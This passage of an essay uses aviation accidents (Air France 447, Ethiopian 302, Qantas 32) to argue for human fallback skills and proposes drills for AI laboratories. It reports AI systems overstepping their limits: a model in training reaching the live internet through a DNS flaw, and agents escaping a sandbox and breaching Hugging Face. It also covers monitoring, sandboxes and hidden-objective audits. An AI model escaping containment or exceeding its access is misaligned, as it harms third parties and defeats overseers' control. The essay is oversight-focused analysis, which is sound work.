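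The pilots of Flight 447 did not apply the procedure they had practised, but neither did the other 13 crews, so that omission alone does not explain the crash. Most of the other crews kept a normal cruise attitude or descended a little, which was enough until the probes cleared. In the first minute, handling the aircraft at altitude with skill and restraint seems to have mattered more than diagnosing the problem.

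In 2003, both pilots of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM pulled up suddenly when ice blocked at least two of their probes, the same first mistake made on Flight 447. They recovered because they acted on the stall warning, pushing the nose down hard when it sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

In statements covering 17 similar events, pilots often described the stall warning as surprising and tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation. Air France's written advice may not have helped. In November 2008, the airline told its A330 and A340 pilots about six of these incidents and noted that the crews had not felt the aircraft approaching a stall despite the warning. It made four general recommendations but did not repeat the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

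### Ethiopian Airlines 302: a failure described in writing

Ethiopian Airlines had much more specific instructions before its Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The plane went down about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189. In both cases, a false angle-of-attack reading had activated software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

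After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines written instructions for pilots who found the stabiliser moving by itself. They were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor and move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. This seems to suit a rule-based response, because somebody had foreseen the failure and written down what to do.

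The crew first had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column almost as soon as the aircraft left the ground, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The unwanted stabiliser movement began after the crew had retracted the flaps. It also stopped and started, whereas pilots usually expect a runaway stabiliser to keep moving.

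The crew correctly followed the first step of the written procedure and switched off the motor. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the air loads on the tail probably made the wheel too hard to turn. The pilots appear to have switched the motor back on, which allowed MCAS to push the nose down again. They had never practised the procedure at that speed, with the stabiliser already far out of position and a false stall warning shaking the controls.

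Pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737 needed only a computer-based course and did not have to practise an MCAS failure in a simulator. Bainbridge's doubts about teaching without practical exercises apply strongly here. Pilots can learn what a failure is from a bulletin, but reading it gives them no practice in spotting the failure among other warnings or in controlling the speed at the same time.

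The American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had similarly tested pilots' reactions to unwanted stabiliser movement without the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. Air France's airspeed exercise had also left out the accompanying alarms, so in both cases people prepared for a simpler failure than the one that occurred.

Most of the responsibility still lies with the design. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly, and was not in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS's repeated nose-down commands for the second crash. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central but argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, and that the crew could have saved the aircraft by applying the existing procedures well.

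A skilled crew may survive a dangerous design, but an airline cannot count on every crew doing so. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event. The FAA also required simulator training, but the software change protects crews whether or not they remember it.

### Qantas 32: working out what still functioned

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. According to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), the debris damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft lost one of its two main hydraulic systems, generators on two engines, part of its braking and roll control, and the ability to jettison fuel. Fuel leaked from the left wing.

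The burst engine did more damage than regulators' guidance had led designers to expect, so very probably no drill had combined the same failures. The crew had practised a method for dealing with failures one by one. The A380's warning system lists faults and shows the steps for each, and the crew followed these steps as they had been trained to.

The captain first stabilised the flight. He selected a constant altitude and heading, found that the automatic thrust control no longer worked, and reduced the thrust himself. He then kept control of the aircraft while the first officer worked through the messages. The crew considered returning at once, but the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle near the airport while they dealt with the faults. They reviewed that decision frequently.

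The pilots checked the damage themselves rather than relying on the messages alone. They sent the second officer into the cabin to look at the wing. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out the fuel leak to him on the tail camera view, and he then saw it himself when he looked at the wing. When messages about the fuel system appeared, the crew chose not to transfer any more fuel because nobody knew whether the pipes and tanks were intact. This is knowledge-based reasoning, since the pilots used their understanding of the damage to judge whether a listed step was safe.

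The crew took about 50 minutes to complete the first set of procedures. They then went through the aircraft's systems to find out what still worked and how each loss would affect the landing. The extra pilots entered nine failed systems into a computer program that calculates the landing distance, but it gave no result. They had used the maximum permitted landing weight, which was 41 tonnes less than the aircraft weighed. When they entered the true weight, the program predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres of runway to spare.

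The software calculated that a heavier aircraft would need less runway because of how it applied safety margins. Below the maximum landing weight, it added a margin for each failed system, but above that weight it added the margin only once. The pilots had to question their inputs to get a usable answer. If they had accepted the first result, they might have given up a runway that was long enough.

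Before the approach, the captain tested by hand how the aircraft responded to the controls, and the crew repeated the checks while lowering the flaps and landing gear. These tests showed directly what the aircraft could do, which a list of failed parts could not. On the approach, two alerts warned of too little speed and thrust, and the captain added thrust each time. An earlier message had indicated that such protections were lost, but the alerts were genuine. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody on board was hurt.

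### Experience, extra pilots and time

Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because one captain was learning to assess other crews and another was supervising him. The five pilots had more than 72,000 flying hours in total. The captain in command had 15,140 hours, but only 570 of them were on the A380.

The ATSB credits the crew's teamwork and calls the additional pilots a valuable resource. These pilots made announcements, talked to the cabin crew and gathered information about the damage. But the ATSB thinks the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without them, though they might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks. This is a reasonable judgement by investigators who studied the flight closely, but it can't be tested.

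The Qantas crew's success was also partly due to the aircraft. The autopilot kept working after the explosion, so the captain did not have to fly by hand while solving problems, and the warning system showed the crew most of the faults. The Air France copilots lost their autopilot and got no message identifying the problem. They had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, while the Qantas crew had well over an hour and a half before landing.

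Qantas Flight 32 is strong evidence that a well-trained crew can reason through an unrehearsed combination of failures when it has time and a controllable aircraft. It gives little indication of whether the same pilots would have managed a sudden stall at night. Trainers can still teach the parts of their approach that do not depend on the fault: stabilising the aircraft first, dividing the work, checking the instruments against other evidence and testing what still functions.

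### What accident rates can show

Individual flights cannot show whether training reduces accidents overall. Researchers could use accident statistics from ICAO, EASA and IATA, the airlines' trade association, to compare the rate of loss-of-control accidents before and after upset training became mandatory. But even if the rate had fallen sharply, they could not tell how much the training had contributed.

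These accidents are too rare for a comparison of a few years to show whether a rule worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that airlines had 15 loss-of-control accidents in the five years before a rule and eight in the five years after, while flying the same amount. The rate would have fallen by almost half, but even if the rule made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. With 30 accidents in the ten years before and 15 in the ten years after, a split that uneven would occur by chance much less often. But aircraft and airlines change a great deal in 20 years, and those changes could also explain the fall.

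The timing makes the real comparison even harder. American airlines had to comply with the FAA's rule by 12 March 2019, and Ethiopian 302 crashed two days earlier, so both MAX accidents are in the "before" period. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software. If the number of accidents fell afterwards, removing a dangerous design would account for some of the drop, but an analyst could wrongly credit all of it to upset training.

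Within a year of the deadline, the pandemic had also sharply cut the number of flights. A rate per flight corrects for the smaller total, but not for crews returning after months without flying, or for a different mix of routes and aircraft. Many airlines had started the training before they had to, so the deadline does not neatly separate trained pilots from untrained ones. A worldwide rate also includes countries with different rules and dates.

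Airlines could learn more from events that happen often enough to compare between groups of pilots. Their aircraft record stall warnings, extreme bank angles and large departures from the assigned speed, most of which never lead to an accident. If an airline introduced a new form of training to some randomly chosen groups of pilots a year before the others, it could compare how often these events occurred in each group while everyone flew the same aircraft under the same rules. The comparison would isolate the effect of the training, although fewer stall warnings would not prove that pilots could handle an unfamiliar emergency.

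### Hindsight and the missing successes

A reader who knows how a flight ended can easily see which clue mattered. The copilots of Flight 447 heard the stall warning among other alarms after their airspeed readings had failed, and other crews had also doubted it, so it was harder to recognize as the important clue than it seems in hindsight. To guard against this hindsight, the BEA asked whether a different crew would probably have responded in the same way. The 13 other flights helped to answer that question, but those events were relatively short and the aircraft never came as close to a full stall.

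People can also judge a crew too favorably because they know the outcome was good. Debris from the Qantas engine started a fire inside a wing fuel tank, but the fire soon went out because the conditions could not sustain it. The crew spent 50 minutes on its procedures without knowing this. If the fire had spread, training courses might now use the same careful work as an example of waiting too long to land.

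Successful takeovers are harder to study because many are never reported. Air France pilots reported nine losses of reliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009. After the accident, the airline searched its flight recordings and found six more that were not in any safety report. A trainer who knows only about the crashes cannot tell how often pilots with the same training handle the same problem successfully.

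Reported successes can also mislead. Before Flight 447, Air France interviewed most of the pilots who had reported losing their airspeed readings, and their accounts did not suggest an immediate risk. In autumn 2008 the airline concluded that these incidents did not immediately affect flight safety. It had heard only from crews who had coped, so it knew little about what would happen if a crew reacted badly.

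Better equipment might prevent an accident even when the pilots' training has gaps, but it is tempting to recommend more training whenever pilots make mistakes, partly because a new exercise costs less than a new design. Before Flight 447 crashed, Air France was already replacing the type of probe that failed. The first batch of new probes reached the airline on 26 May 2009, six days before the crash, but the aircraft still had the old ones. Tests suggested that the new type coped better with ice, though not that it would always work. If the new probes had arrived a few months earlier, the pilots might have crossed the Atlantic with the same gaps in their training, and investigators would have had no reason to look for those gaps.

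## Exercises AI laboratories could adopt

Researchers and engineers at AI laboratories increasingly supervise work they used to do themselves. Few outside rules specify what they should practise, but some of their existing habits resemble training in other fields. Evidence from those fields suggests which exercises are worth trying.

### What a takeover would involve

AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approved it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites Google's chief executive for these figures.

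In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. These figures are the respondents' own estimates. The share is probably higher now because the models have become more capable since.

Most of these people still checked what Claude did, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. But they steered it less often. In the company's records, its coding agent's longest unbroken run in each session averaged about 21 actions, up from about 10 six months earlier.

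If the tools failed or became untrustworthy, staff would have to work without them to judge whether an analysis supports its conclusion, trace wrong behaviour to the code that causes it, and diagnose bad training runs. A training run is the process, often weeks long, in which a model learns from data. When one goes badly, the cause could be the data, the code, the hardware or the test that measures progress.

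Anthropic's staff use Claude for debugging more often than for any other task, and 55 percent do so every day. One engineer explained that people who track down a hard bug by hand read a lot of code and documentation irrelevant to the bug, but build a model of how the system works along the way. When they use AI instead, they lose this chance to build the model that knowledge-based reasoning depends on.

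People taking over from automation may have days to diagnose a bad training run but only minutes to respond to a security incident. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, automated monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The responder in such a case has to judge quickly whether the alert is real and whether to stop the run.

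### What laboratories have documented

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) includes a plan for safety drills. A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would call for them, and the framework recommends at least one a year. The drills were meant to prepare the company for fast-moving emergencies by having it practise default responses to "some of the foreseeable scenarios". They were also meant to test whether those responses would hold up against commercial pressure and the company's own culture.

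A drill like this mostly gives people practice in making decisions, such as whom to tell and who can halt a model's development. A company could become very good at these decisions without any engineer having to find a fault unaided. Because the scenarios are foreseeable, the drills mainly prepare people for failures they have already rehearsed.

The 2023 introduction lists managing the drills among the duties of OpenAI's Preparedness team. The introduction to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on measuring dangerous capabilities and building safeguards, and does not mention the drills. The two introductions don't show whether OpenAI ever held a drill or later stopped holding them.

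*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the newer framework doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will take any particular step to reduce risk. OpenAI has since said it is rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), so its commitments may change.

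Some engineers in Anthropic's study said they deliberately solve problems without AI, which is closer to hand flying. One sometimes doesn't ask Claude even when it could "nail a problem", to stay sharp. Others saw no need for such practice. One thought that fading skills would come back if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was before AI.

Anthropic calls its version of Bainbridge's problem the "paradox of supervision". The practice it describes is voluntary, and the study does not report how many people do it, how often, or whether it works. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and the survey was not anonymous, so the accounts may not represent the whole staff.

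The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 is closer to a fault drill. Teams searched a language model for a hidden objective that the organisers had planted. The search is good practice at diagnosis because people have to form explanations of the model's behaviour and test them. To use the game for maintaining unaided skill, a laboratory would need to limit which AI tools the teams could use, include some models with no planted objective, and change the objective each time. A single game cannot show whether taking part makes teams better at finding the next objective.

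OpenAI has also replayed a real incident. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, Business Today reports. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This tested the monitoring system on an incident that OpenAI already understood. The same recording could be used to test whether people can work out what the agents were doing.

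### Four exercises and what they would cost

The exercises and frequencies in this table are proposals. Researchers have not found a best interval for refresher training even in older professions, so a laboratory should treat the frequencies as starting points and adjust them based on its own test results.

| Exercise | How often | What staff know beforehand | What to score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
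| Regular unaided work | Half a day every two weeks | Everything | First attempt at a new unaided task, a few times a year | Lost output |
| Planted faults in verified analyses | Every three months | Some cases contain faults, but not which | Faults found and false alarms | Preparing and reviewing cases |
| Replayed incidents with changed causes | Every three months | It is an exercise, but the cause may differ from the original | Correct cause, time taken, harmful actions | Preparing consistent readings |
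| Unannounced withdrawal of an AI tool | Twice a year | It will happen, but not when | Errors, delays and unexpected dependencies | Disruption |

The evidence for regular unaided work is mixed. The 747 pilots did better at hand flying, which they practised, than at navigation, which they didn't. But in Poland, regular unaided colonoscopies did not prevent the drop in detection.

Engineers should therefore spend most of the half-day on diagnosis. They could look for a bug in somebody else's code, or read the records of a failed training run before asking an AI what went wrong. The laboratory should switch off the AI tools for the session, since some participants in Shen and Tamkin's early trials used AI despite instructions not to.

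Singh and colleagues mention less demanding variants from other workplaces. Some organisations have people handle a minimum number of cases before getting access to AI, or commit to a judgement before consulting it. Shell, the oil company, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. If a laboratory had engineers write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, it would also collect a record of how good their own diagnoses were.

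The output lost during a half-day without AI depends on how much AI adds to a person's productivity. Half a day every two weeks is 5 percent of working time. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude raised their productivity by 50 percent, so an hour without it would yield about a third less, and the programme would reduce total output by about 1.7 percent. If AI tripled a person's output, the reduction would be 3.3 percent. The loss grows as the tools improve, but it can't exceed 5 percent unless the unaided work creates problems that take time to fix later.

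### Planted faults in verified analyses

In this exercise, organisers copy analyses that experts have already verified and plant an error in some of the copies. Reviewers then get a mixture of sound and faulty copies. Gan and Gan suggest errors such as a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or leakage, in which a model has already seen some of the examples used to test it.

Some planted faults should exploit shortcuts that reviewers already take. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A good fault for them would be code that passes every test but does the wrong thing. The organisers need to keep a list of all the faults and work only on copies, so that no planted error reaches a real result.

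There is better evidence that this exercise measures skill than that it builds it. In the experiments described earlier, training with varied problems and many errors helped people with new tasks, but those people were learning to use software or flying in simulators. To make the exercise useful as training, organisers should show reviewers what they missed and which evidence would have revealed it.

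A reviewer who rejects everything will find every fault, so the score has to count false alarms too. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

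Suppose one reviewer flags 50 percent of the faulty cases and 5 percent of the sound ones. That reviewer's score is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Another flags 80 percent of the faulty cases but also 20 percent of the sound ones, and scores 0.842 − (−0.842) = 1.684. The second reviewer finds many more faults, but the two are about equally good at telling faulty work from sound work. A reviewer who flags 95 percent of the faulty cases and 95 percent of the sound ones scores zero.

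A reviewer needs a score of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93 to find 90 percent of faults with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In Gan and Gan's example, people who score 1.645 on their own score 2.99 with an automated checker, which is enough to find 91.1 percent of faults at the same false-alarm rate. Without the checker they miss half of the faults, and a laboratory that tested them only with it would not discover this.

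The same cases can show whether people use the checker well. In Gan and Gan's model, when people and the checker contribute independent evidence, the squares of their separate scores add up to the square of their combined score. People who score 1.645 alone and a checker that scores 2.5 alone should therefore score 2.99 together, the square root of 2.71 + 6.25. A lower score would suggest that people defer to the checker or that both rely on the same evidence, although it could also reflect the information lost when a checker reports only "pass" or "fail".

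These tests need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who scores 1.645. With 20 of each, the same approximation gives about 0.55. In that smaller test, the reviewer's true detection rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 86 percent.

A small exercise every three months therefore can't grade individuals reliably. Ten reviewers could share the 200 cases, which would take each of them five hours at 15 minutes a case. The result would measure the group's skill, so people would also be less likely to see the exercise as an exam.

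### Replayed incidents with changed causes

Replaying an incident helps people recognise it if it happens again. An exercise that keeps the first symptoms but changes the cause makes them diagnose the problem from scratch, and shows whether they notice when a familiar explanation doesn't fit.

For example, suppose a model's newest checkpoint, a copy saved during training, scores much lower on a set of coding problems than yesterday's did. In the original incident, also hypothetical, damaged training data had harmed the model. In the changed version, the model is fine, but an update to the testing software cuts its answers short.

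| What the team can check | Damaged training data | Faulty testing software |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score of the newest checkpoint | low | low |
| Coding score of yesterday's checkpoint, tested again today | normal | low |
| Newest checkpoint's errors when predicting unfamiliar code | more than usual | normal |

An engineer who remembers the original incident might discard the newest checkpoint, remove the suspect data and repeat a day of training for nothing. Another might retest yesterday's checkpoint. That copy of the model has not changed, so if its score has fallen too, the fault is probably in the test. Diagnosing the faulty flow meter in the invented plant required the same kind of reasoning.

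Organisers should leave the cause unchanged in some sessions. Otherwise participants will just learn another rule, that the obvious explanation is always wrong. Some replays should start well before the first alert, with ordinary records, so that participants have to notice the problem themselves.

The score should cover the diagnosis, the time it took and any action that would have made things worse. "We don't know yet" should score higher than a confident wrong answer, especially if the team takes a safe action in the meantime. Most of the material can come from the records of the real incident, but someone who understands the system well has to change every reading that the new cause would affect.

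The best evidence for this exercise is the Delft experiment, in which pilots who practised varied failures did much better on a new combination of them. Those pilots took the test on the same day they practised, so a laboratory would still need to find out how long the benefit lasts.

### Unannounced withdrawal of an AI tool

In this exercise, a coordinator cuts off a team's access to an AI tool for a day, and the team carries on without it. Staff know this will happen at some point in the year, but only the coordinator and a few managers know when.

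People's performance with a tool can be a poor guide to how they will do without it. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students solved more problems while they had an unrestricted AI tutor. After the researchers took the tutor away, they scored below classmates who had never used it.

Withdrawing a tool can also expose hidden dependencies, as Google's earthquake drill did. A team might discover that nobody can release a software update without an AI reviewer's approval, or that the instructions for working by hand are out of date. But two days a year is too little practice to maintain a skill.

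To limit the disruption, the coordinator should exempt any team that is handling a real emergency, leave live safety monitoring alone, and decide in advance when to end the drill. If 20 people each produced a third less for a day, the laboratory would directly lose about seven person-days of work, and missed deadlines could add to that loss.

Openly withdrawing a tool gives people no practice in noticing a failure, because everyone can see that it is gone. In a harder exercise, the laboratory leaves an automated checker running but makes it approve everything, much as Casner and colleagues switched off the 747's alerting system without telling the pilots. A laboratory should do this only with copies of old work, because a checker that secretly approves everything would be dangerous in live use.

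### Keeping some faults for testing

If a laboratory trains people on every kind of fault it can think of, it will have none left to test them with. It should sort the faults into classes before training starts and keep some classes back. The planted-fault exercise might use these:

| Kind of failure | Fault | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed | Some test questions also appear in the training data | Yes |
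| Related novel | The training data contains translations of some test questions | No |
| Unrelated novel | The grading program marks blank answers as correct | No |

Reviewers who have learned only to search for identical questions will miss the translations. Those who have learned the principle of asking what the model could have seen before the test have a good chance of finding them. That principle won't help with the grading program, so reviewers would have to notice that the scores look wrong and investigate how the program produced them.

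People outside the training team should write the faults that the laboratory reserves for tests, because trainers may otherwise drift towards teaching them. A fault is new to trainees only the first time they see it, so after a test it can join the training set, and somebody has to write a replacement.

To compare two exercises, the laboratory could assign teams to them at random, give both groups the same amount of time, and test everyone three and six months later, before any briefing. It should report results for the three kinds of failure separately, because an average could hide that a group had improved only on rehearsed failures, by learning to recognise a few patterns.

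Gan and Gan propose a related study for laboratories that are about to introduce a new checking tool. Every team would eventually receive the tool, in random order. Researchers would test people's unaided skill before and after they receive it, and could give randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether the training prevents a decline.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

People need enough skill at the start of an outage to last until help arrives. In Gan and Gan's earlier example, people lose 10 percent of their skill each period and wait four periods for retraining, so they have to manage the current period and the next three with the skill they already have. The table follows two teams that need a skill level of 1.

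| Skill at the start | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

If a team loses 10 percent each period, one that starts at exactly the required level of 1 falls below it after the first period. To still be at 1 after three periods, a team would have to start at 1/0.9³ = 1.372, or at 1.63 if the loss were 15 percent each period.

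Gan and Gan measure skill as the square of d′, minus the small amount that people without the relevant training would score. Their figures imply that, to find 90 percent of faults in the fourth period with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, people would have to find about 96 percent at the start. A laboratory whose staff only just meet the 90 percent standard when tested shortly before an outage therefore has no reserve to cover a later decline.

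A laboratory would need to use its own rate of loss and delay, and could estimate the delay from how long new staff take to become competent. The calculation also assumes that people gain nothing from checking by hand during the outage, but they may quickly get back into the habit, which would reduce the reserve they need.

### How a better checker could weaken the reserve

Gan and Gan also model how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. In each period, the organisation decides how much routine work to reserve for practice and how much training to pay for, aiming to minimise the total cost of practice, training and missed errors. In the model, skill falls by 15 percent per period unless practice or training replaces it, and the checker is out of action 20 percent of the time, mostly in long outages.

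They compare three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. After the checker has been working for a long time, the results are as follows.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when an outage begins | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
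| Errors found ten periods into the outage | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Everyone in the model is careful and knows that skills fade, but the organisation with the strongest checker still stops practising because extra human skill would prevent very few errors while the checker works. When the checker fails, the organisation immediately starts rebuilding its skills and nearly catches up within ten periods, but it misses most errors at first.

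The stronger checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long history, the organisation with the stronger checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0 percent. During outages, however, the first organisation misses 41.3 percent and the second misses 23.0 percent.

These percentages come from the model and do not measure any real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the costs and rates of loss as illustrations. They also assumed that people and the checker contribute independent evidence, that the organisation knows which kind of error to look for, and that it realises when the checker has failed. If a tool helped people learn, or made their expertise more useful, a better version might not weaken the reserve.

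A laboratory could test setting a minimum standard for unaided error detection alongside its targets for ordinary performance. In the model, requiring people to find at least half of the errors during any outage would not raise costs with the two weaker checkers and would raise them by about 15 percent with the strongest.

A quicker remedy is to accept more false alarms while the checker is down. When the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, the organisation with the strongest checker finds 50.6 percent of errors at the start of an outage, up from 21.5 percent. Its people also send back more sound work for another look, and their skill does not change.

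### Who gets the practice

Singh and colleagues built an economic model of the same choice in which AI can become more capable, producing better work when it functions, or more reliable, failing less often. The company decides how much to involve each worker in tasks that the AI does better. Involving workers lowers output now but builds their skills for later.

If workers can't change employers, the company values their skill only as a fallback for when the AI fails, so it gives the most practice to the least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. If workers can change employers, they prefer jobs that build valuable skills, and the company may give more of the practice to the most skilled workers to attract them.

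This result also comes from a model, but it points to a risk for AI laboratories, which compete hard for experienced staff. That competition might lead them to offer interesting unaided work to senior engineers while juniors, who have never learned to do the job by hand, spend their time approving AI output. A minimum amount of practice for everyone would guard against this.

### The case against more practice

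Practice often loses more output than it saves. Suppose an engineer completes nine tasks a day with AI and six without it. Working without AI one day a month means completing 36 fewer tasks a year. If that practice keeps the engineer's unaided rate at six instead of letting it fall to four, it saves two tasks on each day the tools are down. The tools would have to be down for 18 days a year for the practice to break even, and that number rises as the AI improves.

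These invented figures leave out the harm an undetected error could do, which is the main reason to maintain the skill. But they show why a sensible manager might cut practice and why a laboratory should reserve it for work where a missed error would be serious.

Unlike pilots, laboratories can usually stop. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (in which a model learns by trial and error) in 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold. Gan and Gan point out that a laboratory may need little or no human reserve if it can wait safely until a tool works again. The same is true if a second checker provides enough information.

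Spending on better automation might protect more than spending on practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Software can also watch every training run at all hours, which people could not do however much they practiced.

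A second checker protects only against errors it doesn't share with the first. Two AI models might rely on the same incorrect reference material and approve the same wrong result. The laboratory can test for this by giving both models the planted faults and counting how many they both miss. People should practise on those faults first, since the automation won't catch them.

A pause helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it doesn't identify the cause. OpenAI's monitoring system passes suspicious cases to people who investigate and act, so its protection depends partly on their judgement. Before restarting a training run, someone has to decide whether the fault has gone, often while colleagues are waiting and the delay is costing money. The drills in OpenAI's 2023 framework, meant to test decisions against commercial pressure, would help people prepare for that decision.

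Being able to pause changes which skills are worth practising. A laboratory that can stop safely has little reason to train people to write code quickly by hand, because the work can wait. It has a much stronger reason to train them to diagnose faults, because they could restart the work with the fault still there after a wrong diagnosis.
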